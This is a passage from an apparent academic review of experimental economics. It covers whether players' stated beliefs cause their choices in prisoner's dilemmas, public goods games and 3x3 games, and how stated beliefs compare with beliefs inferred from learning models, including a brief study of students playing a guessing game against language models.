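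The effect is not precisely estimated (p = 0.063), and it has an alternative explanation. In pilot sessions, the experimenters announced the feedback more briefly, and it had no significant influence on first moves. They then explained aloud that one of the nine choices on the screen would be the partner's. If some students still ignored the number and assumed others would choose as they did, beliefs would have produced part of the gap that looks like a taste for cooperation.

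Without controls, students who had cooperated as second movers were more likely to cooperate as first movers than those who had defected, by 40 points in the baseline group and 63 points in the group that made predictions. If the direct effect of preferences is 11 to 26 points, beliefs account for well over half of the larger gap but possibly less than half of the smaller one. This comparison is rough because the groups consisted of different people. The published version, *Preferences and beliefs in a sequential social dilemma* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2014), concludes that the correlation arises "primarily" through beliefs and that preferences also have a direct effect.

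Comparing the two groups also shows how much stated beliefs exaggerate the influence of expectations. Going from four to five expected cooperators raised first-mover cooperation by about 34 percentage points in the group that made predictions, while the same increase in actual cooperators raised it by only about 15 points in the informed group. Among informed students, 63 percent made the first move that would earn a risk-neutral player the most, compared with 83 percent of those acting on their own guesses.

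### Testing models of fairness with stated beliefs

In Blanco and colleagues' game, researchers can misjudge a player's preferences if they make the usual assumption that her beliefs are correct. A student might repay cooperation when she moves second but defect when she moves first. If she knew that 55 percent of second movers cooperate, Fehr and Schmidt's model could explain her defection only if α, which measures how much she minds being behind, were above about 0.19. If she believes that only a third of them cooperate, the model predicts that she would defect even with an α of zero, so researchers can't infer anything about her α from her first move.

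Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, used stated beliefs to compare six utility functions from the literature on social and moral preferences. Each participant chose as both first mover and second mover, and predicted what other second movers would do. The comparison used Selten and Krischker's method, which scores a utility function higher for allowing the choices people made and lower for allowing too many others. The functions differed clearly in how much behaviour they explained, with or without a correction for the number of free parameters, and the best explained about 80 percent. A conventional maximum-likelihood analysis gave largely the same results.

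Miettinen and colleagues also modelled how participants formed their beliefs. Like Blanco and colleagues, they found a consensus bias, but they also found that participants overestimated the chance of outcomes that paid them well. This optimism counteracts the pessimism that projection produces in defectors, so a defector's stated belief about others' cooperation can be too high or too low.

Their comparison of models allows beliefs to be inaccurate or to depend on preferences, since a player can act on a projected belief like any other. But it requires people to state the belief they act on. Someone who picks a prediction to suit a move will look consistent with almost any model, and the 80 percent may include some such cases.

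### Moving beliefs from outside

To measure how much a belief affects a choice, researchers need an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the belief and can affect the choice only through it. If the instrument raises what players expect others to contribute by 2 tokens and raises their own contributions by 1, each additional token they expect causes them to contribute half a token more. Players' own inclinations cannot produce this result, because they do not determine which value of the instrument each player gets.

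In *Beliefs and actions in the trust game*, Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsaecker (2014) randomly varied the amount that trustees sent back. Only the investor learned about the variation, as the 2010 version of the paper explains. Two equally trusting investors could therefore expect different returns by chance alone, and the trustee could not react to the difference. Stated beliefs had a significant causal effect on investment, about as large as the ordinary regression suggested.

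This is good evidence that expectations cause investment. But the random process changed how much money an investor could expect back, not her opinion of the trustee's character. A purely selfish investor would also send more if she expected more back, so the result does not show that people repay expected kindness.

*On the Dynamics of Contributions and Beliefs in Repeated Public Good Games* (Smith, 2014) reanalyses data from an experiment that Smith first published on in 2013. In the experiment, 64 people played 20 rounds of a public goods game in fixed groups of four. Each person had 10 lab dollars per round, with a return of 0.5 per dollar contributed. They also guessed the average contribution of the other three members, for a small payment.

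Smith could not manipulate beliefs after the fact, so he used variation from the previous round. He predicted each player's belief from her previous belief and the others' previous contributions, and used only the predicted part to explain her contribution. Her current choice could not have influenced either predictor. Each extra dollar she expected from the others raised her contribution by 0.39 dollars, compared with 0.77 in the ordinary regression. Smith also estimated the effect of contributions on beliefs, using a player's previous contribution as the instrument. Each extra dollar she contributed raised the amount she expected from the others by 0.15 dollars.

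A projection effect of 0.15 looks too small to double the slope, but contributions vary much more than beliefs. If nothing else links the two, the ordinary slope should be

(0.39 + 0.15r)/(1 + 0.15² × r),

where r is the variance of other influences on contributions divided by the variance of other influences on beliefs. The overall standard deviations of 2.98 for contributions and 1.91 for beliefs imply an r of about 2.4, which gives a slope of 0.71. Projection of the estimated size could therefore account for most of the difference between 0.39 and 0.77.

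Smith's instruments are more open to question than a random draw. A player whose partners gave little last round may cut her contribution out of annoyance, regardless of what she expects them to do next. The previous round would then affect her choice directly, and the estimate of 0.39 would be wrong. Smith found no sign of this in a statistical test (p = 0.17), but the test only checks whether the two instruments yield compatible estimates. His regressions also compare each player with herself in other rounds, so they leave out any lasting tendency of cooperative people to expect more cooperation, the kind of projection that Blanco and colleagues studied.

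Earlier players' contributions provide a cleaner instrument for beliefs. In *Instrumenting Beliefs in Threshold Public Goods*, de Oliveira, Spraggon and Denny (2016) ran a threshold public goods game on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each member of a four-person group received 10 cents, and if the group contributed at least 20 cents in total, every member received 20 cents. Before predicting and contributing, 564 participants saw the contributions of ten previous players who would not be in their group. Most of these lists were random draws, but some were chosen to average a low 2 cents or a high 8 cents.

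Each extra cent in the average on the list raised stated beliefs by about 0.28 cents, and each extra cent of belief caused contributions to rise by 0.65 cents. The ordinary estimate was 0.70, which was not statistically significantly different. Participants gave more when they expected the others to give more, as conditional cooperators do. Around the threshold, a player maximising her own money would instead give less. If the other three give 5 cents each, she should add the missing 5, but if they give 6 each, she needs to add only 2.

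The margin of error around 0.65 runs from about 0.40 to 0.90, so this experiment cannot rule out an effect nearly as small as Smith's. Participants could also have taken the list as a sign of what people *ought* to give, which could affect their contributions without changing their predictions. But once de Oliveira and colleagues controlled for stated beliefs, neither the average nor the spread of the contributions on the list had a detectable effect.

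| Experiment | What moved beliefs | Ordinary estimate | Causal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues, trust game | random changes in what trustees return | not significantly different | 0.54 to 0.56 |
| Smith, 20-round public goods game | the previous round | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| de Oliveira and colleagues, one decision | a list of ten earlier contributions | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| de Oliveira and colleagues, second decision | a list of ten earlier contributions | 0.44 | 0.45 |

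The figures for the trust game come from de Oliveira and colleagues, who also give Smith's 2013 estimates as 0.45 to 0.57. In the last row, 438 people had already made a choice without the list, and the regression takes that choice into account.

### How much each explanation can claim

Changing people's beliefs changed their choices in all of these experiments, so projection and excuses cannot explain the whole correlation between beliefs and choices. The causal effect of beliefs is about half of the ordinary estimate in Smith's repeated game and about nine tenths of it in the one-shot threshold game. This effect is the largest part of the correlation in most of the experiments, though its share depends on how the researcher asks about beliefs.

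Based on Smith's data, projection accounts for up to half of the correlation within the same person over time. It matters more between people, but there it is compatible with beliefs having a causal effect. In the sequential dilemma, students seem to have formed beliefs partly from their own inclinations and then acted on those beliefs. A direct preference for cooperating or defecting accounts for the remaining 11 to 26 points.

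Excuses are the hardest part to measure because none of these experiments isolates them. Smith's participants entered the contribution and the guess on the same screen, which makes it easy to match one to the other, while de Oliveira and colleagues asked for the belief first. They suggest that this difference might explain why only Smith found that the ordinary regression overstated the effect, but the two games also differed in length, rules and participants. Blanco and colleagues had students choose their second move, then state their guess, then choose their first move, so a student who had just decided to exploit a cooperator could excuse it by guessing that most others would do the same.

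The main risk in studying defection is assuming that defectors who expect little cooperation from others are willing to cooperate themselves. In the group that made predictions, the 27 students who defected as first movers expected fewer than three of the nine others to repay cooperation. That was reason enough to defect, and with better information some of them would probably have cooperated for the money. But only five of the 27 would have repaid a partner who cooperated first. The other 22 would probably have defected in a simultaneous dilemma, where defecting always earns more, however much cooperation they expected.

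## Whether players act on their stated beliefs in one-shot games

Researchers can use a player's stated belief to separate pessimism from unwillingness. They work out what a willing player would do at that belief, and attribute any defection it doesn't explain to unwillingness. This works only if players act on the beliefs they state. Suppose a player reports a 0.9 chance that her partner will cooperate, would prefer to cooperate at those odds, and defects anyway. She has a belief-action gap, a mismatch between her prediction and her move, and this method wrongly counts her as unwilling.

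A prisoner's dilemma is a poor test of whether players act on their stated beliefs, because a selfish player earns more by defecting whatever she believes. Economists have mostly used 3×3 games instead, in which two players each simultaneously pick one of three options and the most profitable option depends on what the other player does. They count how often a player picks the option with the highest average payoff given her stated belief. A player who chose at random would do so a third of the time.

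### Choices that ignore the prediction

In the best-known test, *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008), participants played 14 different 3×3 games once each and predicted their opponents' choices. On average, they failed to best respond to their own predictions in almost half of the games.

In *Stated Second and First Order Beliefs and Decisions in Normal-Form Games* (2001), an early version of their paper, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker asked participants to choose an option, predict the opponent's choice, and predict what the opponent expected. They varied the order of these tasks between groups, which made a modest difference. In *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (2024), Wolff and Folli report that participants best-responded to their stated beliefs 52 percent of the time, or 59 percent when they stated their beliefs first.

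The mismatches were systematic, with predictions reflecting deeper strategic thinking than choices. Economists measure this depth in levels. A level-1 player assumes her opponent is equally likely to pick any option and chooses the best reply. A level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent, so she has to consider the opponent's payoffs as well as her own. In the 2004 version of *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker write that participants apparently paid more attention to the opponent's incentives when predicting than when playing. They also fitted one statistical model to the choices and predictions together, allowing for noise, and still rejected the hypothesis that the two were consistent.

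### A mismatch in one game

A game from Rey-Biel's (2005) *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games* illustrates such a mismatch. The row player earns the following amounts in pounds, and the column player gets the rest of the £12.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Middle | 5 | 11 | 9 |
| Down | 3 | 1 | 10 |

The column player earns the most on average from Left, so anyone who considers the column player's payoffs should expect that choice. Suppose the row player predicts that seven of ten column players will choose Left, two Centre and one Right. Up then earns her £7.40 on average, Middle £6.60 and Down £3.30. If she ignores the column player's incentives and treats the three columns as equally likely, Middle looks best, at £8.33 against £8 for Up. A row player who predicts seven, two and one but chooses Middle has considered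 her opponent's incentives only when predicting. A researcher who assumed that she acted on her prediction would have to conclude that she prefers an expected £6.60 to an expected £7.40.

On average, the 40 row players in Rey-Biel's experiment expected 68 percent of column players to choose Left and 22 percent to choose Centre. Given those average beliefs, Up has an expected payoff 70 pence higher than Middle, yet 13 of the 40 chose Middle. Some of the 13 may have been following their own beliefs, because Middle is the better reply for anyone who thinks Centre is more than two thirds as likely as Left. But 17 of the 40 did not choose the best reply to their own stated beliefs, so at least four players chose Up against their stated beliefs.

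### Why the rate was higher in Rey-Biel's games

Rey-Biel's 80 participants were London students who had not studied economics, and they best responded to their stated beliefs in 73 percent of the ten games. The published version, *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (Rey-Biel, 2009), reports 67 percent.

Rey-Biel's 2005 design differed from that of Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker in three ways. In Rey-Biel's games, the two players' earnings always added up to the same amount, so no choice could increase their total. Participants predicted how many of ten people would choose each option, which is easier to picture than the probability that one person will choose it. The payoffs were small whole numbers of pounds, so participants did not have to convert a laboratory currency.

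All three features could have helped, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The constant total probably contributed little, because Wolff and Folli give Rey-Biel's published rates as 69 percent for games with a constant total and 65 percent for games without one. The format of the question, the simpler numbers and the choice of games remain possible explanations.

In the constant-total games, players could also find a good option without predicting the other player's choice. The equilibrium option in these games is the one with the highest worst payoff, which in the game above is Up, with a minimum of £7. In a follow-up experiment where one player moved first, 22.5 percent of first movers said they had looked for the row with the highest minimum. If some players did the same in the simultaneous games, their choices could match their predictions without depending on them, so the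 share of choices that came from beliefs may be lower than 73 percent.

### What produces the mismatches

Simple mistakes explain only a small part of the gap between players' stated beliefs and their actions. Wolff and Folli treat an error rate of 5 to 10 percent as standard. In Rey-Biel's follow-up, second movers saw the first mover's choice and picked the most profitable reply 94 percent of the time. People make many more mistakes when they have to rely on a belief about what the other player will do.

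Some choices look like mistakes only because the test assumes that players want the highest average payoff and don't mind risk. In another of Rey-Biel's games, the row player could take £5 for certain. Given the row players' average prediction, a riskier option was worth £5.25 on average, but 37 of 40 took the £5. Random mistakes would have spread choices over all three options, so caution is the more natural explanation. Players best-responded to their stated beliefs about half the time in the two games where a player had a safe option like this, compared with about 79 percent of the time in the other eight.

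Small losses may also have made players careless. Rey-Biel's participants lost an average of about 30 pence per game by not best responding, or more than £1 for each choice that didn't match their beliefs, compared with an average payoff of £6. But Rey-Biel paid for only one of the ten games, so each mismatched choice reduced a player's expected earnings by about 11 pence on average.

Concern for the other player's payoff seems to matter little in these games. Half of Rey-Biel's participants played versions in which one cell split the £12 equally. The other half played versions in which that cell paid £7 and £5, and they behaved no differently. The change was only £1 per player, so this is a weak test.

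Wolff and Folli's experiment rules out risk aversion and concern for others as reasons for not acting on stated beliefs. In each of 24 tasks, 55 participants in Konstanz picked one of four labelled boxes and won 7 euros if a randomly drawn participant from an earlier experiment had picked a different box. Their choices could not affect anybody else's earnings. They could win only 7 euros or nothing, so the best choice was the box they thought the other participant was least likely to have picked, however much they disliked risk. They then reported a probability for each box and were paid for these reports under the binarized scoring rule. The choice and the report were paid in different tasks, so participants could not hedge. They best responded to their stated beliefs only about 68 percent of the time.

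Before choosing, participants saw between 0 and 360 of the earlier choices. Wolff and Folli expected more information to produce more consistent behaviour, but it made no difference on average. They then tested a belief-sampling model, in which a player has a range of possible beliefs and draws one at random each time she consults them. Information that agrees with her hunch narrows the range, while information that contradicts it widens the range unless there is a lot of it. Both effects appeared in the data and cancelled out.

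The model implies that a willing cooperator can defect while reporting a high belief, a combination that was supposed to identify players unwilling to cooperate. Suppose the inequity-averse player from the first section, who cooperates only if her belief is above 0.8, is unsure about her partner. The figure that comes to mind is 0.9 seven times out of ten and 0.6 the other three. If she averaged them, she would report 0.81 and cooperate. If she instead draws one figure when she chooses and another when she predicts, then 21 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.7) she will defect and report 0.9, and another 21 percent of the time she will cooperate and report 0.6.

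Wolff and Folli developed the model after seeing the first results, so two later experiments provide a better test of it. In one, participants reported their beliefs, waited seven seconds and reported them again without new information. They often gave different answers, and the model predicted when they would. The instructions said the researchers wanted to know whether estimates change over time, which may have encouraged people to change them, but this would not explain why the changes occurred where the model predicted. The other experiment measured how certain people were of their beliefs and gave further evidence that less certain people best respond less often. The link between uncertainty and inconsistency remained after Wolff and Folli controlled for the cost of a mistake.

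Another possibility is that players form a belief only when asked for one. If so, asking before they choose should make their choices match their beliefs more often. In Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's games, asking first raised the rate of matching choices by only seven points, and in Rey-Biel's, the order of the tasks had no detectable effect on choices or beliefs. Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, structured participants' deliberation before they chose in one-shot 3×3 games. Even then, only just over half of the choices agreed with participants' own stated values and beliefs, so having a belief in mind is evidently not enough to make people act on it.

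### Better consistency in a public goods game

The 3×3 games are abstract, and participants had never played them before. People seem to act on their stated beliefs more often in a more familiar setting. In *When best-replies are not in equilibrium*, Wolff invited only people who had taken part in at least five earlier experiments, including a public goods game. Participants filled in a contribution table like the one used in Zurich, then played a one-shot game in groups of three and predicted the others' contributions. Wolff defined a best response by the participant's own table rather than her earnings, so a conditional cooperator who matched the contributions she expected counted as consistent.

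The overwhelming majority of participants best responded to their beliefs, although many of those beliefs were wrong. Wolff attributes the contrast with Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker to the participants' experience and the less abstract game. The test was also more lenient because participants could state several guesses about the others, so each contribution had more chances to fit one of them. The Zurich players, who gave amounts between their table entries and their stated beliefs, were less consistent by this standard.

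### Predicting and playing against people and language models

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) tested whether players act on their stated beliefs in a guessing game, and compared play against humans with play against language models. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. With two players, the lower number always wins, so zero cannot lose.

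The 72 students first played several versions of the game against one another. They then predicted how the 17 others in their session had chosen in the two-player version. Of the 72, 17 (24 percent) had picked a number consistent with their own predictions. When Barak and Costa-Gomes told them the choices of eight opponents, 59 (82 percent) found a winning number. Most of the students could do the arithmetic but did not apply it to their own predictions.

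The figure of 24 percent is hard to compare with the other rates. Barak and Costa-Gomes counted a choice as consistent only if it was no higher than the lowest number the student had predicted for anyone. A student who expected one person to pick 10 and everybody else to pick more than 30 would fail by choosing 20, though this lowered her chance of the prize by only 1 in 17, worth about 18 pence. The test was also too easy for students who chose zero, which is consistent with any prediction. Twelve of the 17 consistent students had chosen zero, so only the other five had picked numbers that could have failed.

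Later, the students played a three-player version against ChatGPT and Claude. They chose 23 on average, compared with 29 against two other students, and the number who chose zero rose from three to 11. Practice may explain part of the lower average, since everyone played the humans first. The difference in averages was no longer significant after excluding the session that started with the three-player human game.

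When Barak and Costa-Gomes asked the students to explain their choices, six of the 11 who chose zero said they expected the models to reason their way to zero. Four said they expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero, so that everyone would share the prize. Both models (ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, since superseded) had picked 50, so any lower number would have beaten them.

Four students' unpaid explanations are thin evidence that people expect cooperation from models, especially since the students gave them after choosing and may have wanted to justify their choices. Cooperation also means less here than in a dilemma, because a three-way tie only divides the same £3. Barak and Costa-Gomes did not ask for predictions of the models' choices, so their data cannot show whether people act on beliefs about models as poorly as they do on beliefs about other people.

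### How many mismatches to allow for

Best-response rates depend on the number of options, because a random choice is right more often when there are fewer. To compare them with a choice between cooperating and defecting, suppose that a share s of choices follow the stated belief and the rest are random picks among k options. The best-response rate is then

s + (1 − s)/k.

With three options, a match rate of 52 percent gives an s of 28 percent. With two options, half of the remaining 72 percent would match by chance, leaving 36 percent mismatched. The table applies this calculation to the other experiments, including a two-option experiment by Manski and Neri. The match rate for that experiment comes from Wolff and Folli.

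| Experiment | Options | Best responses | Mismatches expected with two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 36% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, beliefs first | 3 | 59% | 31% |
| Rey-Biel, varying total | 3 | 65% | 26% |
| Rey-Biel, constant total | 3 | 69% | 23% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 21% |
| Manski and Neri | 2 | 89% | 11% |

In Blanco and colleagues' experiment, 17 percent of first movers went against their own guesses, which is within the same range. It is therefore reasonable to assume that 10 to 30 percent of players in a one-shot dilemma will act against their stated beliefs, with the lower end for simple games and experienced players.

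Even a 20 percent rate of unintended moves can make defection a poor sign of unwillingness to cooperate. Suppose 100 players each report a 0.9 chance that the other player will cooperate, and at that belief 80 want to cooperate and 20 do not. If a fifth of each group make the move they do not intend, 16 willing players defect and four unwilling ones cooperate. The researcher then sees 32 defections, half of them by players who were willing to cooperate.

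If the researcher knows the mismatch rate e, she can correct the total. When a share d of the players defect, the share who are unwilling is

(d − e)/(1 − 2e),

which gives 20 percent for d = 0.32 and e = 0.2. But the answer depends heavily on e. At a mismatch rate of 10 percent, the same 32 defections imply that 27.5 percent are unwilling, and at 30 percent they imply only 5 percent. The correction also assumes that both groups make mistakes equally often, whereas a selfish player has less room for error in a dilemma, where she should defect at any belief.

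Unlike corrections of this kind, the strategy method can show which of the 32 defectors were unwilling to cooperate. Players choose a response to each possible move by the other player, so they don't have to apply an uncertain belief, which they could do wrongly.

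## Stated and inferred beliefs in repeated games

In a one-shot game, researchers can learn what a player expects only by asking her. In a repeated game, they can also use her partner's past moves to estimate what she expects next. This estimate is called an inferred belief, and making it cannot change how anyone plays, because players aren't asked anything. But it depends on a model of how people learn, and several experiments have compared the estimates from such models with the beliefs that players state.

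### How a learning model infers a belief

The simplest model, fictitious play, assumes that a player expects her partner to cooperate as often as he has cooperated so far. Weighted fictitious play gives recent rounds more weight, multiplying each observation by a discount factor γ for every round that has passed since. After t rounds, the inferred probability that the partner will cooperate next is

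bₜ₊₁ = (xₜ + γxₜ₋₁ + γ²xₜ₋₂ + … + γᵗ⁻¹x₁) / (1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵗ⁻¹),

where x is 1 for a round in which the partner cooperated and 0 for a round in which he defected. If γ is 1, every round counts equally. If γ is 0, only the last round counts, which economists call a Cournot belief.

Suppose a partner cooperates, cooperates, defects, cooperates and defects. With a γ of 0.5, the five rounds have weights of 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, which add up to 1.94. The weights of the three cooperative rounds add up to 0.69, so the inferred belief is 0.69/1.94, or about 0.35.

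| After round | Partner's move | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | cooperates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | defects | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 4 | cooperates | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 5 | defects | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0 |

The belief equation from the Zurich public goods experiment has nearly the same form, with a γ of about 0.57, but Fischbacher and Gächter could estimate it from players' stated beliefs. Without stated beliefs, researchers have to estimate γ from a player's choices. They assume that the more an option would earn her given the inferred belief, the more likely she is to choose it, and they look for the γ that makes her actual choices most probable.

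Inferring beliefs from choices requires researchers to know what the player wants, which is what cooperation experiments try to find out. It also requires choices that depend on beliefs, and a selfish player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma defects whatever they believe. The main comparisons of stated and inferred beliefs therefore use games of pure conflict, in which the most profitable option depends on what the opponent will do.

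### Sixty rounds against the same opponent

In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) had 28 New York University undergraduates play such a game for 60 rounds in fixed pairs. Each player chose Green or Red, and the two players always divided 8 points. Player 1 received the following amounts.

| | Player 2 chooses Green | Player 2 chooses Red |
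|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Green | 6 | 3 |
| Player 1 chooses Red | 3 | 5 |

Player 1 should choose Green if she thinks Player 2 will choose it with a probability above 0.4. If Player 1 chooses Green, Player 2 should choose Red, so both have reason to be unpredictable. Before every choice, players wrote down the probability they gave to each of their opponent's moves and could earn up to 10 cents for accuracy under a quadratic scoring rule.

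Stated beliefs moved by 28 percentage points on average from one round to the next. After 20 rounds, fictitious play cannot produce such swings, because one more observation changes the average of past choices by less than 5 points. Stated and inferred beliefs differed by about 25 points on average, compared with 33 for two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 100, and the gap did not close over the 60 rounds.

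The stated beliefs predicted choices much better. Players best-responded to them about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for both fictitious play and Cournot beliefs. Choosing at random would have matched the best response 50 percent of the time. When Nyarko and Schotter fitted a choice model to each player separately, the average squared error was 0.126 with stated beliefs and 0.206 with weighted fictitious play. Always predicting a 50 percent chance would give an error of 0.25.

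Estimates of γ were also unreliable. The value that brought weighted fictitious play closest to a player's stated beliefs was usually around 1, while the value that best explained the player's choices averaged about 0. This second estimate was negative for half the players, which would mean that seeing Red two rounds ago made them expect Red less. A researcher who had only the choices would have concluded that the players had very short memories.

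Stated beliefs predicted the opponent slightly worse than fictitious play beliefs did. Players earned $4.26 on average for their predictions and would have earned $4.43 by reporting fictitious play beliefs. This is partly because the scoring rule penalizes extreme reports, and the stated beliefs did better under a linear rule. The pattern also suggests that some players chose a move first and then wrote down a prediction to match. Nyarko and Schotter reply that if players had secretly chosen by fictitious play, their moves would have agreed with it more often. This rules out only fictitious play as the hidden method. Someone who picked Red on a whim and then reported a belief to justify it would produce the same data, so the 75 percent may overstate how much players relied on their beliefs.

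A second group of players changed opponents after every round, which might have led them to rely on a steady average of everyone they had met. Their stated beliefs still moved by 22 points a round, and they still best-responded to those beliefs more often than to either kind of inferred belief.

### A game in which inferred beliefs did better

Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, got a different result in a game with more unequal payoffs. The row player earned $3.80 if she chose "up" and the column player chose "left", and 20 cents if they chose "down" and "right" respectively. Otherwise the column player earned 20 cents and the row player earned nothing. Fixed pairs played 36 rounds. Some players made no predictions, some guessed their partner's move without payment, and some reported probabilities under a quadratic scoring rule.

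The scoring rule changed row players' choices in the first 12 rounds, while the unpaid guess had no detectable effect. Column players, whose payoffs were nearly equal, did not change their play in either case. Rutström and Wilcox suggest that the $3.80 payoff automatically attracts row players to "up", and that having to state a probability makes them consider how unlikely "left" is.

The inferred beliefs fit this account. Among row players who made no predictions, the learning model's estimate of the initial belief in "left" was 0.89, although only 40 percent of column players chose it in the first round. Among those who faced the scoring rule, the estimate was 0.45, close to the actual 35 percent. The first group may have been that optimistic. But the model assumes that people respond only to expected earnings, so if players were impulsively attracted to the $3.80, the inferred belief would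 be too high.

Rutström and Wilcox also tried a richer learning model, in which a player tracks what her partner does after each of the four possible outcomes of a round and combines this with the ordinary weighted average. If her partner usually plays "right" after losing to "up", she will expect "right" after that outcome even if he plays "left" fairly often overall. The estimated weight on the conditional record was about 0.3. The table compares the three kinds of belief for the row players who faced the scoring rule.

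| Belief | Size of swings | Correlation with choosing "up" | Correlation between changes in belief and changes in choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 1.19 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Weighted fictitious play | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Richer learning model | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

The size of swings is the standard deviation of round-to-round changes in beliefs divided by the standard deviation of the beliefs. Stated beliefs again swung more than twice as much as beliefs from weighted fictitious play. They scored 1.19, not far below the 1.41 expected from a player who drew a new number at random every round.

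The inferred beliefs predicted the level of play better, but the advantage was small and statistically convincing only for the richer model. The comparison also favored them, because Rutström and Wilcox fitted them to the same choices they were used to predict. The answer format further handicapped stated beliefs. For row players, "up" is the better choice whenever the chance of "left" is above 5 percent, but players reported beliefs in steps of 10 percent, so every answer except zero implied the same move. For column players, whose payoffs were not so lopsided, the results closely resembled Nyarko and Schotter's.

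Stated beliefs are therefore an indirect measure of what a player expects. If a player has no definite expectation until someone asks, as Rutström and Wilcox also suspect, her answer is itself an estimate, and a model given the same history may sometimes produce a better one.

### Cooperation with a known or unknown last round

Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, returned to the prisoner's dilemma for this comparison. About 300 people played a series of matches, each with a new partner. In one version, every match lasted eight rounds. In the other, each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, so matches averaged eight rounds but nobody knew when a match would end. Players earned 51 points each if both cooperated and 39 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 63 and the cooperator 22.

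Two selfish players who know that round eight is the last should defect in it, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in round seven, and the same reasoning leads back to defection in round one. When players don't know which round is last, cooperating can earn more. A player who cooperates for eight rounds with a partner who would punish any defection forever earns 408 points, while defecting from the start earns 63 + 7 × 39, or 336. Against someone who always defects, trying cooperation once earns her 17 points less than never trying it. If she thinks these are the only two kinds of partner, she should try cooperation whenever she puts the chance of meeting the cooperative kind above 17/89, or 19 percent.

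Aoyagi and colleagues did not mention beliefs until participants had finished four matches, to avoid influencing how they approached the game. From then on, participants chose a move, then stated the probability that their partner would cooperate, before seeing the partner's choice. The binarized scoring rule determined their pay for the belief they stated in one randomly drawn round. Cooperation looked similar to that in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs and no belief questions.

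A little over 80 percent of players cooperated in the first round of both the version without a known end and the eight-round version. Averaged over all rounds, stated beliefs were within 2 percentage points of actual cooperation, but players made consistent errors in some rounds. They underestimated first-round cooperation by 11 points in the version without a known end, and overestimated round-seven cooperation by 9.5 points in the eight-round version.

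Players' beliefs depended on when the match would end as well as on the partner's past actions. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, they put the probability that the partner would cooperate again above 95 percent if the match had no known end, but below 60 percent if round eight was the last. Weighted fictitious play gives 100 percent in both cases, whatever the value of γ, because the partner has never defected.

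Even accurate beliefs about the next move did not determine what players did. Among those who put the partner's chance of cooperating in round one below 50 percent, 55 percent cooperated anyway in the eight-round version and 39 percent did in the other version. Players with the same stated belief were also more likely to defect late in an eight-round match than early. A player who plans ahead needs to know how the partner will respond to her move, and a prediction of his next move does not include that.

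### From predictions of moves to beliefs about strategies

A strategy specifies a move after every possible history. Aoyagi and colleagues recover beliefs about whole strategies from the round-by-round predictions. In their simplified example, a player believes her partner is following one of three strategies: always defect, always cooperate, or "grim", which cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever.

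A subject thinks her partner is playing "always defect", "always cooperate" or "grim", and before round one she puts the chance of cooperation at 0.6. Only "always defect" starts with a defection, so she must give it a probability of 0.4 and the other two 0.6 between them. She then defects and her partner cooperates, which rules out "always defect". In round two, a grim partner will punish her by defecting, while an unconditional cooperator will cooperate again. If she now puts the chance of cooperation at 0.1, a tenth of the 0.6 must have been on "always cooperate". Her original beliefs were therefore 0.40 for "always defect", 0.06 for "always cooperate" and 0.54 for "grim".

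If both players had cooperated in round one, her second prediction would not have separated the last two strategies, because both strategies would have continued to cooperate. Many matches are like this, so Aoyagi and colleagues had to pool participants. They sorted them by which of ten strategies best described their play, then estimated one set of beliefs for each group. The resulting beliefs are partly stated and partly inferred, because the method assumes that people update by Bayes' rule and that everyone in a group started with the same beliefs.

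The list of strategies included tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, and threshold strategies, which play grim until a certain round and then defect whatever the partner does.

| Strategy | Eight rounds: share playing it | Eight rounds: share expected | No known end: share playing it | No known end: share expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 12% | 7% | 9% | 14% |
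| Defect from round 6 | 8% | at most 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Defect from round 7 | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Defect from round 8 | 22% | 29% | 1% | 0% |
| Grim | 8% | 11% | 18% | 32% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 9% | 36% | 14% |

Players correctly expected threshold strategies in the eight-round version and conditional cooperation in the version with no known end. Aoyagi and colleagues also conclude that people tend to underestimate how many others use less cooperative strategies. Average beliefs support this for the eight-round version, where the two least cooperative strategies in the table made up 20 percent of play but players on average expected at most 11 percent. In the version with no known end, players on average overestimated how many others would use "always defect" instead.

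People in the eight-round version were too optimistic partly because behaviour kept changing. They defected earlier as they gained experience, and their beliefs moved in the same direction but too slowly to catch up. Projection probably contributed, since most groups overestimated how many others used their own strategy. For instance, people who defected from round seven put all their probability on partners who would cooperate at least as long as they did.

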